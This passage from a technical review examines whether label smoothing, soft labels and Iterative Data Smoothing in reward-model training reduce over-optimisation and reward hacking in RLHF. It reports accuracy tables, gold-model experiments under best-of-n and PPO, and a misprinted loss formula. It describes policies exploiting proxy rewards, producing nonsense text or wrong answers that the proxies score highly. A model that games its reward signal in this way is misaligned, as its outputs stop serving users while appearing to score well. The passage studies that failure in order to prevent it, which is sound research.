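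The earlier paper also includes PPO training curves. With no KL penalty, the KL divergence rose sharply late in training under the plain and margin reward models, and grew steadily under the three that corrected suspect labels. This is encouraging, but neither paper tracks a gold score, so the experiment cannot show where over-optimisation began or whether soft labels delayed it.

Voting by several reward models is still in use. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) applies it to reward models for images and text, and flips the labels of the most negative half of the pairs with negative strength. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead take q from the fraction of a pair's annotators who prefer each response. The second paper distinguishes this from merely smoothing hard labels, because its goal is to reproduce those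 fractions. If a pair has only three annotators, though, they may all agree. Then q is 1 and, as with hard labels, no finite gap minimises the loss.

Developers can also assign targets to ratings by hand, for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which makes the preferred gaps 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that such targets, like margins and weights, are arbitrary because they aren't based on a model of how people give ratings. It proposes learning the thresholds between ratings from the data. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested annotator agreement as soft labels in the Bradley–Terry loss and found them hard to use effectively, even though agreement is an unusually clean measure of preference strength.

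### Iterative Data Smoothing

Iterative Data Smoothing needs neither extra annotators nor a committee of models. Zhu and colleagues start with a target y = 1 for the recorded preference and, after each epoch (one pass over the data), mix in the reward model's own prediction:

new y = (1 − w)·y + w·σ(Δ).

The reward model then trains on the new targets. In the language-model experiments the weight w was 0.7. If the model gives a recorded preference a probability of 0.9 after the first epoch, its target becomes 0.93. At 0.5 the target becomes 0.65, and at 0.1 it becomes 0.37, which favours the rejected response. If the model's probability doesn't change, each update of the target multiplies the gradient by 0.3.

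The method is meant to help with responses that are rarely compared in the data. In the example with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, a single unlucky comparison put the third response infinitely far above the first. Pairs that appear more often get larger training steps, but every pair's target moves at the same speed. If a pair has 1,000 comparisons, its scores reach the right gap before the targets have moved much. If it has only one, the target moves towards the model's prediction while that is still near one half, so training stops pushing the scores apart before they have changed much. In the example, if all scores start at zero, the first response ends about half a point above the third, so an optimiser correctly picks the first, whereas label smoothing would leave the third ahead.

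Stopping after one epoch has a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues show that a single gradient step from equal scores gives each response a score proportional to its wins minus its losses, so a response with only one comparison stays close to its starting score. This may explain why one epoch works so well in practice. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), validation loss and accuracy were best after one epoch and substantially worse after longer runs.

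There is a theoretical complication. Zhu and colleagues prove that their equations for the method settle only when all scores are equal, which would make it essential to stop in time. But those equations use one shared target for a pair's records, whichever response won. The published algorithm keeps a target for each record, and an isolated pair then settles wherever its average target meets the prediction. For small steps, the final gap satisfies

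Δ = k(p − σ(Δ)),

where p is the share of records favouring the first response and k is the speed of the scores relative to that of the targets, which grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. If k is 0.1 for one comparison, a lone verdict produces a gap of only 0.05. With 1,000 comparisons k is 100, and a true gap of 1 comes out at about 0.95. So the method, unlike label smoothing, takes account of how much evidence there is.

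Zhu and colleagues tested the method with a 6-billion-parameter gold model. They sampled labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, trained proxies of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and used PPO to optimise a small language model against each. The plain proxies began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss under Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling. For PPO, the team used the version of each proxy with the lowest validation loss, so extra epochs did not put the plain proxies at a disadvantage. Gold scores still fell after a few thousand PPO steps with the plain proxies, but kept rising with Iterative Data Smoothing. On a summarisation dataset, the proxies differed little in loss and accuracy, but the gold scores again differed significantly.

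Of the 2024 results, this is the most direct evidence that softer labels can reduce over-optimisation. However, the labels contained only random noise, which the method was designed to handle. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the preference data may also contribute to over-optimisation. If the reward model learned such a bias in the first epoch, the bias would enter the new targets as if it were evidence. The argument about rare comparisons also needs adapting to real data, where most responses appear in only a few pairs. The relevant count there is how often a feature, such as a style or a topic, appears in the data, rather than how often a particular response does.

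### The same doubt for every pair

The table gives the gradient for two pairs of responses, each scored 4 points apart by the model. In the first pair the model's ranking contradicts the label, as a good model's might if the label is wrong, and in the second it agrees with the label. Where the gradient is negative, training raises the score of the recorded choice relative to the other response.

| Method | Loss or target | Gradient at Δ = −4 | Gradient at Δ = 4 | Preferred gap |
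|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | −log σ(Δ) | −0.98 | −0.02 | none |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | target 0.95 | −0.93 | +0.03 | 2.94 for every pair |
| Error rate, ε = 0.05 | −log[0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05] | −0.24 | −0.02 | none |
| Margin, m = 3 | −log σ(Δ − 3) | −1.00 | −0.27 | none |
| Strength-based soft label | target σ(µ̂) | 0 if µ̂ = −4 | 0 if µ̂ = 4 | µ̂ |
| Iterative Data Smoothing, after one update | target 0.3 + 0.7σ(Δ) | −0.29 | −0.01 | depends on the evidence |

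Uniform smoothing softens every label by the same amount, whether the preference is clear or essentially random. Strength-based soft labels and Iterative Data Smoothing distinguish between these cases, and both can reverse a label that the rest of the data contradict.

It is less clear whether that advantage justifies the extra work, because the PPO experiments compared both methods with the plain loss and left out uniform smoothing. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) finds the same omission in research on soft labels for other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Uniform smoothing takes almost no work to apply, and without it as a control, some of the gains credited to better labels could come from the labels simply being softer.

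## Label smoothing and accuracy on held-out comparisons

Researchers have tried uniform smoothing on scalar reward models, the ordinary kind that gives each response one score, mostly as a baseline for their own methods. They usually report accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. In theory, smoothing should hardly affect accuracy. With plenty of data, it moves each predicted preference towards one half but never past it, so the same response still gets the higher score. Any improvement has to come from less overfitting when the data are scarce or noisy.

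### Figures for Gemma-2-2B

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained plain and smoothed versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, for comparison with a Bayesian reward model. The training pairs came from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, and so did 8,000 of the test pairs. The other tests use different prompts and responses. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, MT-Bench supplies human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, and RewardBench has groups of pairs for chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The figures are percentages:

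| Training pairs | Loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Plain | 74.5 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| 40,000 | Smoothed | 74.7 | 81.5 | 74.7 | 76.6 |
| 400,000 | Plain | 76.6 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| 400,000 | Smoothed | 76.6 | 85.4 | 75.4 | 79.2 |

Label smoothing raised accuracy slightly on MT-Bench and RewardBench, lowered it on HHH-Alignment and made almost no difference on new pairs from the training source. By comparison, ten times as much data raised the plain model's accuracy by about two points on every test.

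Several of these differences are too small to interpret. With 8,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone. HHH-Alignment has a little over 200 pairs, so each pair changes accuracy by about half a point, and the 2.7-point drop amounts to five or six pairs.

### The 2024 figures and their copies

Early in 2024, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Secrets of RLHF Part II* that label flipping and smoothing "effectively alleviate preference noise". Later that year, in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and trained for two epochs with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Duan and colleagues later followed the design of this experiment.

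For Gemma-2B, the predecessor of Gemma-2-2B, smoothing lowered accuracy on Unified-Feedback from 68.8% to 68.5% with 40,000 training pairs and from 72.1% to 71.5% with 400,000. On HHH-Alignment, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 68.8% with 40,000 pairs and from 73.4% to 72.1% with 400,000. On MT-Bench, it rose from 69.1% to 71.9% with 40,000 pairs and stayed at 71.2% with 400,000.

The RewardBench results moved further, and in both directions. With 40,000 pairs, smoothing reduced Gemma-2B's average from 64.5% to 61.1% but raised that of Mistral-7B, a larger open model, from 68.2% to 72.1%. With 400,000 pairs, Gemma-2B improved from 68.2% to 70.6% and Mistral-7B stayed at 76.3%. The next table breaks these results down, together with the newer ones for Gemma-2-2B. Each entry is the smoothed model's accuracy minus the plain model's, in percentage points:

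| Reward model and training pairs | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 40,000 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 400,000 | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.8 | +5.6 | +1.7 |
| Gemma-2B, 40,000 | −4.2 | +1.7 | −6.1 | −4.6 | −3.4 |
| Gemma-2B, 400,000 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | +12.1 | +2.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 40,000 | +4.4 | −3.6 | −7.2 | +21.8 | +3.9 |
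| Mistral-7B, 400,000 | +0.6 | −2.6 | −0.9 | +2.8 | 0.0 |

Mistral-7B's gain with 40,000 pairs came entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 79.7%. Its average over the other three groups fell by 2.1 points. Without the reasoning group, smoothing would have lowered the average in all four 2024 comparisons. Factors unrelated to smoothing also change reasoning accuracy a lot. Mistral-7B scored only 43.6% on reasoning when trained on the same 40,000 pairs with a margin loss.

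Two later papers reprint some of these numbers, which should not be counted as new tests of smoothing. Duan and colleagues print the 2024 paper's plain and smoothed results for Gemma-2B beside their own results for Gemma-2-2B. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its smoothed RewardBench figures from the 2024 paper and credits it.

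However, the plain Gemma-2B baseline that Zhang and colleagues report for 40,000 pairs differs from the original, apparently because they retrained it. Its average is only 0.3 points lower, but it scores 66.2% on safety, compared with 59.9% for the original, and 58.4% on reasoning, compared with 64.8%. Smoothing lowers Gemma-2B's reasoning score by 4.6 points relative to the original baseline but raises it by 1.8 points relative to the new one. Retraining the plain model may therefore be enough to change whether smoothing appears to help or hurt reasoning.

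Neither Yang and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues report how much these accuracies vary between random seeds. Yang and colleagues trained three reward models with different seeds for an ensemble, but they report only its combined accuracy. Excluding the copied results, the two papers contain 18 comparisons of plain and smoothed accuracy on clean data. Smoothing raised accuracy in 8, lowered it in 7 and left it unchanged in 3. It lowered HHH-Alignment accuracy in all four comparisons and never lowered MT-Bench accuracy. This could be a real pattern, but the four results on each benchmark aren't independent because they use the same pairs. Yang and colleagues concluded that smoothing brought no consistent improvement.

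Smoothing may also have had little to correct in their setting. Validation loss levelled off during the second epoch, when they stopped training, so the plain reward model had not begun to overfit badly. They report only one value of ε, and another might have done better.

There is a further doubt about the loss they used. The formula in their appendix is

L = −[(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(Δ)].

The second term should contain −Δ, and the sign between the terms should be a plus. As printed, the formula reduces to −(1 − 2ε) log σ(Δ), which at ε = 0.1 is the plain loss multiplied by 0.8. No finite Δ minimises this loss, and the AdamW optimiser used here largely cancels changes in the loss's scale, so training would hardly differ from the plain version. A difference of 21.8 points on reasoning would be surprising between two such similar runs, so the mistake is probably only in the text, though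 confirming that would require checking the code. Zhang and colleagues reprint the faulty formula.

### Training labels with added errors

If smoothing mainly protects against wrong labels, it should help more when more labels are wrong. Duan and colleagues repeated their comparisons with errors in 25% of the training labels. For Gemma-2-2B, smoothing raised RewardBench accuracy from 67.5% to 74.7% with 40,000 pairs and from 76.4% to 78.4% with 400,000. For Gemma-2B, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 65.8% with 40,000 pairs but fell from 67.3% to 66.8% with 400,000.

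The 7.2-point gain for Gemma-2-2B is the best result for smoothing in either paper. Most of the gain comes from reasoning, where the plain model scored 53.0% and the smoothed one 74.6%. But a margin loss, which pushes the model harder in the wrong direction when a label is wrong, reached 72.8% on the same data, so the plain model's low score may be the result of a bad training run.

Other tests show little sign of a general benefit from smoothing. On new pairs from Unified-Feedback, smoothing lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy from 66.0% to 65.7% after training on 40,000 noisy pairs, and from 69.5% to 68.5% after training on 400,000. On HHH-Alignment, it raised the same model's accuracy by 5.2 points with the smaller training set and lowered it by 6.1 points with the larger one.

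### Accuracy and results after optimisation

Even a reliable gain in accuracy would not guarantee better answers from best-of-n or PPO, because accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, while both methods favour the highest-scoring responses. Suppose that 1% of a language model's responses to a prompt are worthless, but the reward model scores them above all the others and ranks everything else perfectly. It misorders a random pair only when exactly one of the two responses is worthless, which happens about 2% of the time, so its accuracy is 98%. Best-of-n picks a worthless response whenever the sample contains one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^n, or 15% at n = 16, 63% at n = 100 and 98% at n = 405. Another reward model could have the same accuracy but misorder only pairs of nearly equal quality, and best-of-n would then pick a response almost as good as the best in the sample.

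Real reward models make concentrated errors of this kind. On RM-Bench, another set of test pairs, the plain Gemma-2B model trained by Duan and colleagues ordered 76.4% of the easy pairs correctly. On the hard pairs, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, it ordered only 33.6% correctly, well below chance. Its overall accuracy of 57.3% does not show this preference for length and formatting, which an optimiser can exploit.

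In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. For each proxy, they compared the improvement in gold score with the improvement from optimising the gold model directly. The rank correlation between this result and the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Under PPO, choosing the most accurate proxy gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about the same as if that proxy's policy always ranked second.

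These correlations are far from zero, so accuracy is informative. But proxies with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality, and smoothing usually changes accuracy by only a point or two. Accuracy predicted the PPO results best when the test pairs compared excellent responses with middling ones, and the best-of-n results best when they compared middling responses with poor ones. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the language model towards responses that the gold model ranks highly.

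A reward model that is more accurate on pairs from the training source can even be worse at choosing responses. In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues found that scalar reward models did better than generative ones on such pairs but chose worse responses under best-of-n, as judged by a separate model. They tested label smoothing only on the generative models.

The strongest evidence that accuracy predicts performance comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on the new benchmark strongly predicted best-of-n performance. For reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the reward model and language model came from the same model family. This fits the higher correlation that Wen and colleagues found for best-of-n.

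A reward model's accuracy can predict the results of reinforcement learning much better on one benchmark than on another. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes training with 17 reward models and GRPO, a relative of PPO. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its own benchmark correlates much better with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks do. Each comparison comes from the designers of the benchmark that did better.

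*R-Align* (2026) covers a range of accuracy close to the one at issue for smoothing, but for generative reward models that give reasons for their choices. The models' accuracies on one benchmark were all between 73% and 76%, and the correlation with performance after reinforcement learning was only 0.37. A stricter score that also considers whether the stated reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95. Many of the correct choices evidently came from bad reasons, which would not be reliable on new responses.

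Besides the shift in responses, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that the prompts in a benchmark may differ from those used in reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested the effect of the prompts with four small language models. Accuracy on 500 of the training prompts was a much better guide to which reward model would produce the better language model than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with the quality of the resulting language model.

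Yang and colleagues also optimised language models against their reward models, using prompts from Unified-Feedback. Their accuracy test on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs is therefore the closest to the optimisation setting, although it doesn't use the optimised models' own responses. Smoothing lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy on this test by 0.3 points with the smaller training set and 0.6 with the larger, too little to predict whether smoothing would make gold scores better or worse.

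## Gold scores of smoothed reward models under best-of-n and PPO

Yang and colleagues tested whether label smoothing protects a reward model from over-optimisation. They report that with smoothed reward models, under both best-of-n and PPO, the proxy score rose while the gold score fell rapidly, and the optimised answers were worse than those from the other baselines. They added this comparison, one paragraph and four plots in an appendix, when they revised their June 2024 paper that October. Their main experiments, on other kinds of reward model, show how much improvement was possible.

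### The gold model, the proxies and the optimisers

This experiment is a smaller version of the gold-model experiment by Gao and colleagues. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback, labelled 20,000 pairs from the same collection. The team trained proxy reward models on those labels, starting from either Gemma-2B or Mistral-7B. The smoothed proxies used ε = 0.1, as in the accuracy tests.

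The language model under optimisation was always Gemma-2B. In the best-of-n runs it generated up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. The proxy picked one response per prompt, and the gold model scored it. At n = 405 the KL divergence is about 5 nats. The team shifted all scores to start at zero, so a gold score here is the gain over taking a single response at random.

The PPO runs made one pass over the 20,000 training prompts, with responses of up to 512 tokens and four rounds of updates on each batch. The KL coefficient β was 0, so only the length of the run limited how far the language model could move from its starting point. The proxies had already been trained on these prompts, so only the responses they scored during PPO were new.

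Besides the plain loss, the main comparison included a margin loss, an ensemble, and the team's own method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). The ensemble combined three plain reward models with different random seeds and scored a response by either the average or the lowest of their three scores. GRM trains the reward model to keep its ability to generate text while it learns to score.

### Results under best-of-n

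With Mistral-7B proxies, GRM's picks had an average gold score of 1.5, and the plain proxy's picks averaged 0.5. If these scores are treated as gaps over a typical random response in the Bradley–Terry model, the gold model would prefer the picks about 82% and 62% of the time, respectively. Both proxies started from the same network and were trained on the same 20,000 labels, so the labels held enough information for a better training method to gain a full point of gold score. Smoothing apparently gained none of it, since Yang and colleagues rank it below their other baselines.

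Some baselines' gold scores, including the plain Mistral-7B proxy's, levelled off or fell beyond 4 nats, or about 150 samples per prompt, while their proxy scores kept rising. GRM's gold score rose throughout. The margin loss and the ensembles also made selection more robust, especially the ensemble that used the lowest score, but none matched GRM.

The best-of-n curve fitted by Gao and colleagues gives a sense of how much decline a test of this size can reveal. On that curve, the share of the peak gain lost at a distance d is (d/d₀ − 1)², where d is the square root of the KL divergence and d₀ is its value at the peak. If the gold score peaks at 4 nats, it has lost only 1.4% of its peak gain by n = 405, which would look like a plateau on a plot. For larger losses the peak has to come much earlier:

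| Share of peak gain lost by n = 405 | KL at the peak | Samples at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 4.0 nats | about 150 |
| 10% | 2.9 nats | about 48 |
| 50% | 1.7 nats | about 14 |

If the smoothed proxy's gold score fell rapidly under best-of-n, its errors must have begun to outweigh its useful judgements within a few dozen samples, a scale developers use in practice. However, the sentence describing a rapid fall covers both best-of-n and PPO, and it may fit the PPO curves better.

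The margin loss helped and label smoothing did not, even though a margin widens score gaps and smoothing limits them. This counts somewhat against the idea that overconfidence causes over-optimisation, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The team calculated each margin from the scores that Unified-Feedback records for the two responses, so the margin proxy was trained on information about the strength of each preference. The smoothed proxy was trained only on which response the gold model preferred.

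### Results under PPO

PPO exploited the proxies more readily than best-of-n did. The baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose. Only GRM's gold score rose with its proxy score. A method that helped under best-of-n therefore didn't necessarily help under PPO.

The ensemble that used the lowest score is the clearest case. It gives a bad response a high score only if all three reward models overrate it. This worked fairly well on responses from an unmodified language model. But after PPO against a Gemma-2B version of the ensemble, the language model answered a question about flying a kite with a few broken words, followed by two nonsense words repeated over and over. It did much the same with a question about a record label. Best-of-n samples were unlikely to include such text because Gemma-2B would almost never write it without PPO training.

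One test prompt was about a chef who has cooked 7 of 9 potatoes and needs 3 minutes for each of the rest. The model trained against GRM correctly answered that the rest would take 6 minutes. The models trained against the plain, margin, average-ensemble and lowest-score proxies answered 21, 27, 27 and 18. When asked about the kite, the plain-proxy model summarised the conversation instead of answering, and the margin-proxy model declined to give specific instructions. Yang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often each failure occurred, and none involves a smoothed proxy.

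GPT-4o's judgements support the gold model's finding that GRM does better than the plain proxy under PPO. GPT-4o compared answers from models trained with each reward model on 100 random test prompts. GRM won 68 and lost 27 with Gemma-2B proxies, and won 73 and lost 21 with Mistral-7B. Differences of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. The team didn't report the same check for smoothing, so the smoothing result depends on the gold model alone.

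### What the smoothing comparison supports

The smoothing comparison used Mistral-7B proxies. Yang and colleagues draw two conclusions from it, one better supported than the other.

The first is that smoothing failed to prevent over-optimisation. The two scores show this without any comparison with another method. If ε = 0.1 gave strong protection, the gold score should not have fallen so fast.

Smoothing did worse than the other baselines, but that ranking might not hold with retrained proxies. The choice of test prompts adds little uncertainty because there were 1,000 of them. If gold scores had a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, the average would have a standard error of about 0.06. The random seed used to train the reward model could matter far more, as it may have done in the accuracy tests. Yang and colleagues describe no repeated runs of the optimisation experiments, so smoothing's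 low rank could partly reflect an unlucky training run.

They conclude more broadly that earlier techniques for making reward models robust may not work in RLHF. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one value of ε on one base model. A smaller ε might have harmed the ranking of responses less, and a larger one might have limited the scores more.

### Training labels with added errors

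Yang and colleagues also repeated the main experiments with a random 25% of the training labels reversed, because earlier work had estimated that 20–30% of human preference labels are wrong. Most of the proxies over-optimised more severely under both best-of-n and PPO. GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards.

Smoothing should be most likely to help under these conditions, because the training data contain the kind of error it is meant to allow for. But Yang and colleagues don't single out smoothing when they describe the noisy runs, and they don't mention added errors in the appendix comparison, so that result applies to labels that agree with the gold model. The favourable PPO result for Iterative Data Smoothing, by contrast, came from labels with random noise.

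The noisy runs still provide indirect evidence that softening the average target is not enough to prevent over-optimisation. Reversing 25% of the labels is equivalent on average to smoothing clean ones with ε = 0.25, which gives an average target of 0.75 and a score gap of 1.10, yet most of the noisy runs showed more over-optimisation.

Random reversal is equivalent to smoothing only on average, which weakens the argument. Smoothing gives every pair the same soft target, whereas random reversal gives three quarters of the pairs a correct hard target and the rest a wrong one, with the same pairs wrong in every epoch. A reward model can learn these mistakes, and the harm may have outweighed any benefit from the softer average. Adding smoothing with ε = 0.1 to the reversals would lower the average target only from 0.75 to 0.70, and the corresponding gap from 1.10 to 0.85.

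### Consequences of the misprinted loss

The error in the printed formula for the smoothed loss matters more for gold scores than it did for accuracy. As printed, the formula is the plain loss multiplied by 0.8. If the team's code contained the same error, the "smoothed" proxy was a second plain proxy, and the experiment did not test label smoothing. The proxy's rapidly falling gold score would only confirm that plain reward models over-optimise. Its low rank among the baselines would reflect differences between training runs, which would also cast doubt on the other comparisons.

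If the code was correct and only the formula is wrong, the result still holds, within the limits already described. The accuracy results are only indirect evidence that the code was correct, so the experiment deserves less weight until someone confirms which loss the team used.

The released code is the obvious place to look, but a training log would also settle the matter. The two formulas give different values from the first update, when the reward model has learned nothing and its score gaps are close to zero:

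| | Correct smoothed loss, ε = 0.1 | Loss as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a gap of 0 | 0.693 | 0.555 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.325 | 0 |
| Gradient at a gap of 4 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Gap that minimises the loss | 2.20 | none |

A logged training loss that starts near 0.69 and never falls below 0.325 would suggest that the correct loss was used, while a start near 0.55 would suggest the printed one. Without a log, a saved copy of the reward model could be checked instead. If many of its training pairs had reward gaps far above 2.20, it probably was not trained with the correct loss.

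### The gold model and the missing KL penalty

The gold model and the smoothed proxies both started from 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. The gold model had also trained on all of Unified-Feedback, which supplied the proxies' training pairs, the PPO prompts and the test prompts. If Mistral models tend to overrate a certain style of answer, the proxy and the gold model may both reward it, and the gold score won't reflect the loss of quality. The real decline may therefore have been steeper than the measured one. All the Mistral-7B proxies had this advantage, so it doesn't readily explain why the smoothed ones did worse than the others.

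The experiment measures resistance to a fairly mild mismatch between the proxy and its target, because the proxy had to imitate a model of its own size and family on prompts from a familiar source. With human judges, the differences would be larger and more varied.

The PPO runs are a severe test of label smoothing because they used no KL penalty (β = 0). Smoothing makes the reward scores smaller, so a given penalty would restrain the language model more. A smoothed proxy might then have looked better only because the language model had changed less. The best-of-n runs avoid this problem because every proxy ranks the same number of responses.

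### Later experiments with the same gold model

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used the same gold model, language model and range of n to test their own method. It trains one reward model on preference pairs and on separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. Label smoothing was one of their baselines for accuracy, but the optimisation results they discuss are for other methods.

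The plain proxy failed again when trained on 20,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. Under PPO, the gold score rose slowly and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Under best-of-n with Gemma-2B proxies, the gold score fell as the KL divergence grew.

GRM did less well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments than in the original ones. Under PPO, its gold score rose quickly but then fell, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported a steady rise. Under best-of-n with Gemma-2B, it rose slowly and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and small differences in training could explain the change. Even so, if results for the most robust method in the 2024 paper can change this much when another team tests it, the exact order of the weaker methods is probably unreliable.

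They also trained proxies on Skywork80K, a different preference dataset, and again optimised on prompts from Unified-Feedback. With Gemma-2B, GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n, so a reward model that is robust to PPO, the stronger optimiser, may not be robust to best-of-n. With Mistral-7B, neither the plain proxy nor GRM showed clear reward hacking under either method.

Yang and colleagues found their failure with a Mistral-7B proxy, but in Zhang and colleagues' version a plain Mistral-7B proxy had no clear failure for smoothing to prevent. A new test of smoothing would therefore need a plain proxy that reliably over-optimises, and several training runs of both the plain and the smoothed versions. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tests label smoothing in RLHF, but on a generative reward model, so it doesn't repeat this experiment.

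## The size of reward scores and their order

Yang and colleagues reported that smoothed reward models still over-optimised. One possible explanation is that smoothing mainly shrinks the gaps between scores, and the size of those gaps may have very little effect on best-of-n and PPO. This explanation doesn't depend on their data or choice of model.

Best-of-n keeps the response with the highest proxy score, so its choice depends only on the order of the scores. As an approximation, smoothing pulls each gap between scores towards zero without changing which response is ahead. To the extent that this holds, a smoothed reward model picks the same responses as a plain one, so the gold scores are also the same.

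### Best-of-n with smaller scores

Suppose a language model gives five responses to a prompt. The proxy is right about the first four and badly overrates the fifth. The last column applies the earlier formula for fitted gaps, with ε = 0.1, to each response's lead over A:

| Response | Gold score | Proxy score | Proxy score halved | Proxy score after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
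| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.42 |
| E | −1 | 4 | 2 | 2.05 |

Best-of-5 picks E in all three cases and gets a gold score of −1, although D was available. Smoothing has cut E's lead over D from 2 points to 0.63, but best-of-5 picks the response with the highest reward score, however small its lead.

Gao and colleagues relied on this fact. Their noiseless labels left the proxies miscalibrated, so they rescaled the proxy scores after the experiments, noting that this made no difference to best-of-n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, state the general rule: if the proxy is any strictly increasing function of the true reward, best-of-n remains optimal and no over-optimisation occurs. (The smoothing in their title refers to the selection step, not to labels.)

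Smoothing can therefore change the result of best-of-n only by changing which response comes first, so swapping A and B would have no effect. To help in this example, smoothing would have to move D above E, and nothing in the loss makes that swap more likely. The smoothed loss adds the same ε to the gradient of every training pair, whether a wide gap reflects a real difference in quality or a mistake. If E resembles nothing in the training pairs, no term in the loss applies to it directly, and its score depends on what the reward model learned from other responses.

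### Soft best-of-n

A variant of best-of-n does respond to the size of the scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws the final response at random from the n candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely. Candidate i has probability

P(i) = e^(r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(r_j/T),

where r_i is its proxy score and T is a temperature. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a random pick.

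At T = 1, the original scores in the table give E a probability of 81%. Smoothing lowers this to 47% and raises D's probability from 11% to 25%. But a developer can get most of this effect by raising the temperature. Doubling T, which is equivalent to halving every score, reduces E's probability to 53%.

Some versions of soft best-of-n remove the effect of smoothing. Aminian and colleagues assume calibrated rewards, which replace each score with the share of the starting model's responses that score lower. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes this share. With calibrated rewards, soft best-of-n therefore gives the same probabilities before and after any shrinkage that preserves order.

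Softer selection has had modest benefits. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, sampled 75 candidate actions for a robot at each decision and scored them with a simulator that had deliberate errors. When the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, always taking the top-scoring action completed the task safely in 48.7% of episodes, and soft selection raised this to 53.0%. The figure rose from 47.8% to 52.2% when the arm responded too strongly, and from 44.5% to 45.8% when the predicted positions of objects were noisy. No single temperature was best in every setting. Each setting had 600 episodes, so even the largest difference is only about one and a half standard errors.

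Khattar and colleagues also divided the scores by a measure of their usual spread before applying the temperature. Halving all of a reward model's scores would halve the spread too, so the probabilities wouldn't change.

### PPO and the KL coefficient

The size of the scores matters more directly in PPO, because the objective weighs them against the KL penalty. For a single prompt, PPO tries to maximise

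J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_start(y)],

where the sums run over all responses y. The ideal policy appeared earlier, in the discussion of infinite score gaps. To derive it, define

π*(y) = π_start(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_start(y)] + β log Z.

Substituting this into J cancels π_start and leaves

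J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the KL divergence is zero. The ideal policy is therefore π* itself.

The reward enters this policy only through the ratio r/β, so halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling β. This also follows directly from the objective, since r/2 − β·KL is half of r − 2β·KL. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to trace the curve of the highest reward attainable at each KL, by varying β. Uniformly rescaling the scores changes which point on that curve a given β reaches, but doesn't move the curve.

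The five responses show how misleading a comparison at equal β can be. Suppose the starting model gives each of them a probability of 20%. The ideal policies are then:

| Proxy scores | β | Probability of E | KL in nats | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 20% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Plain | 1 | 81% | 0.91 | −0.54 |
| Smoothed | 1 | 47% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
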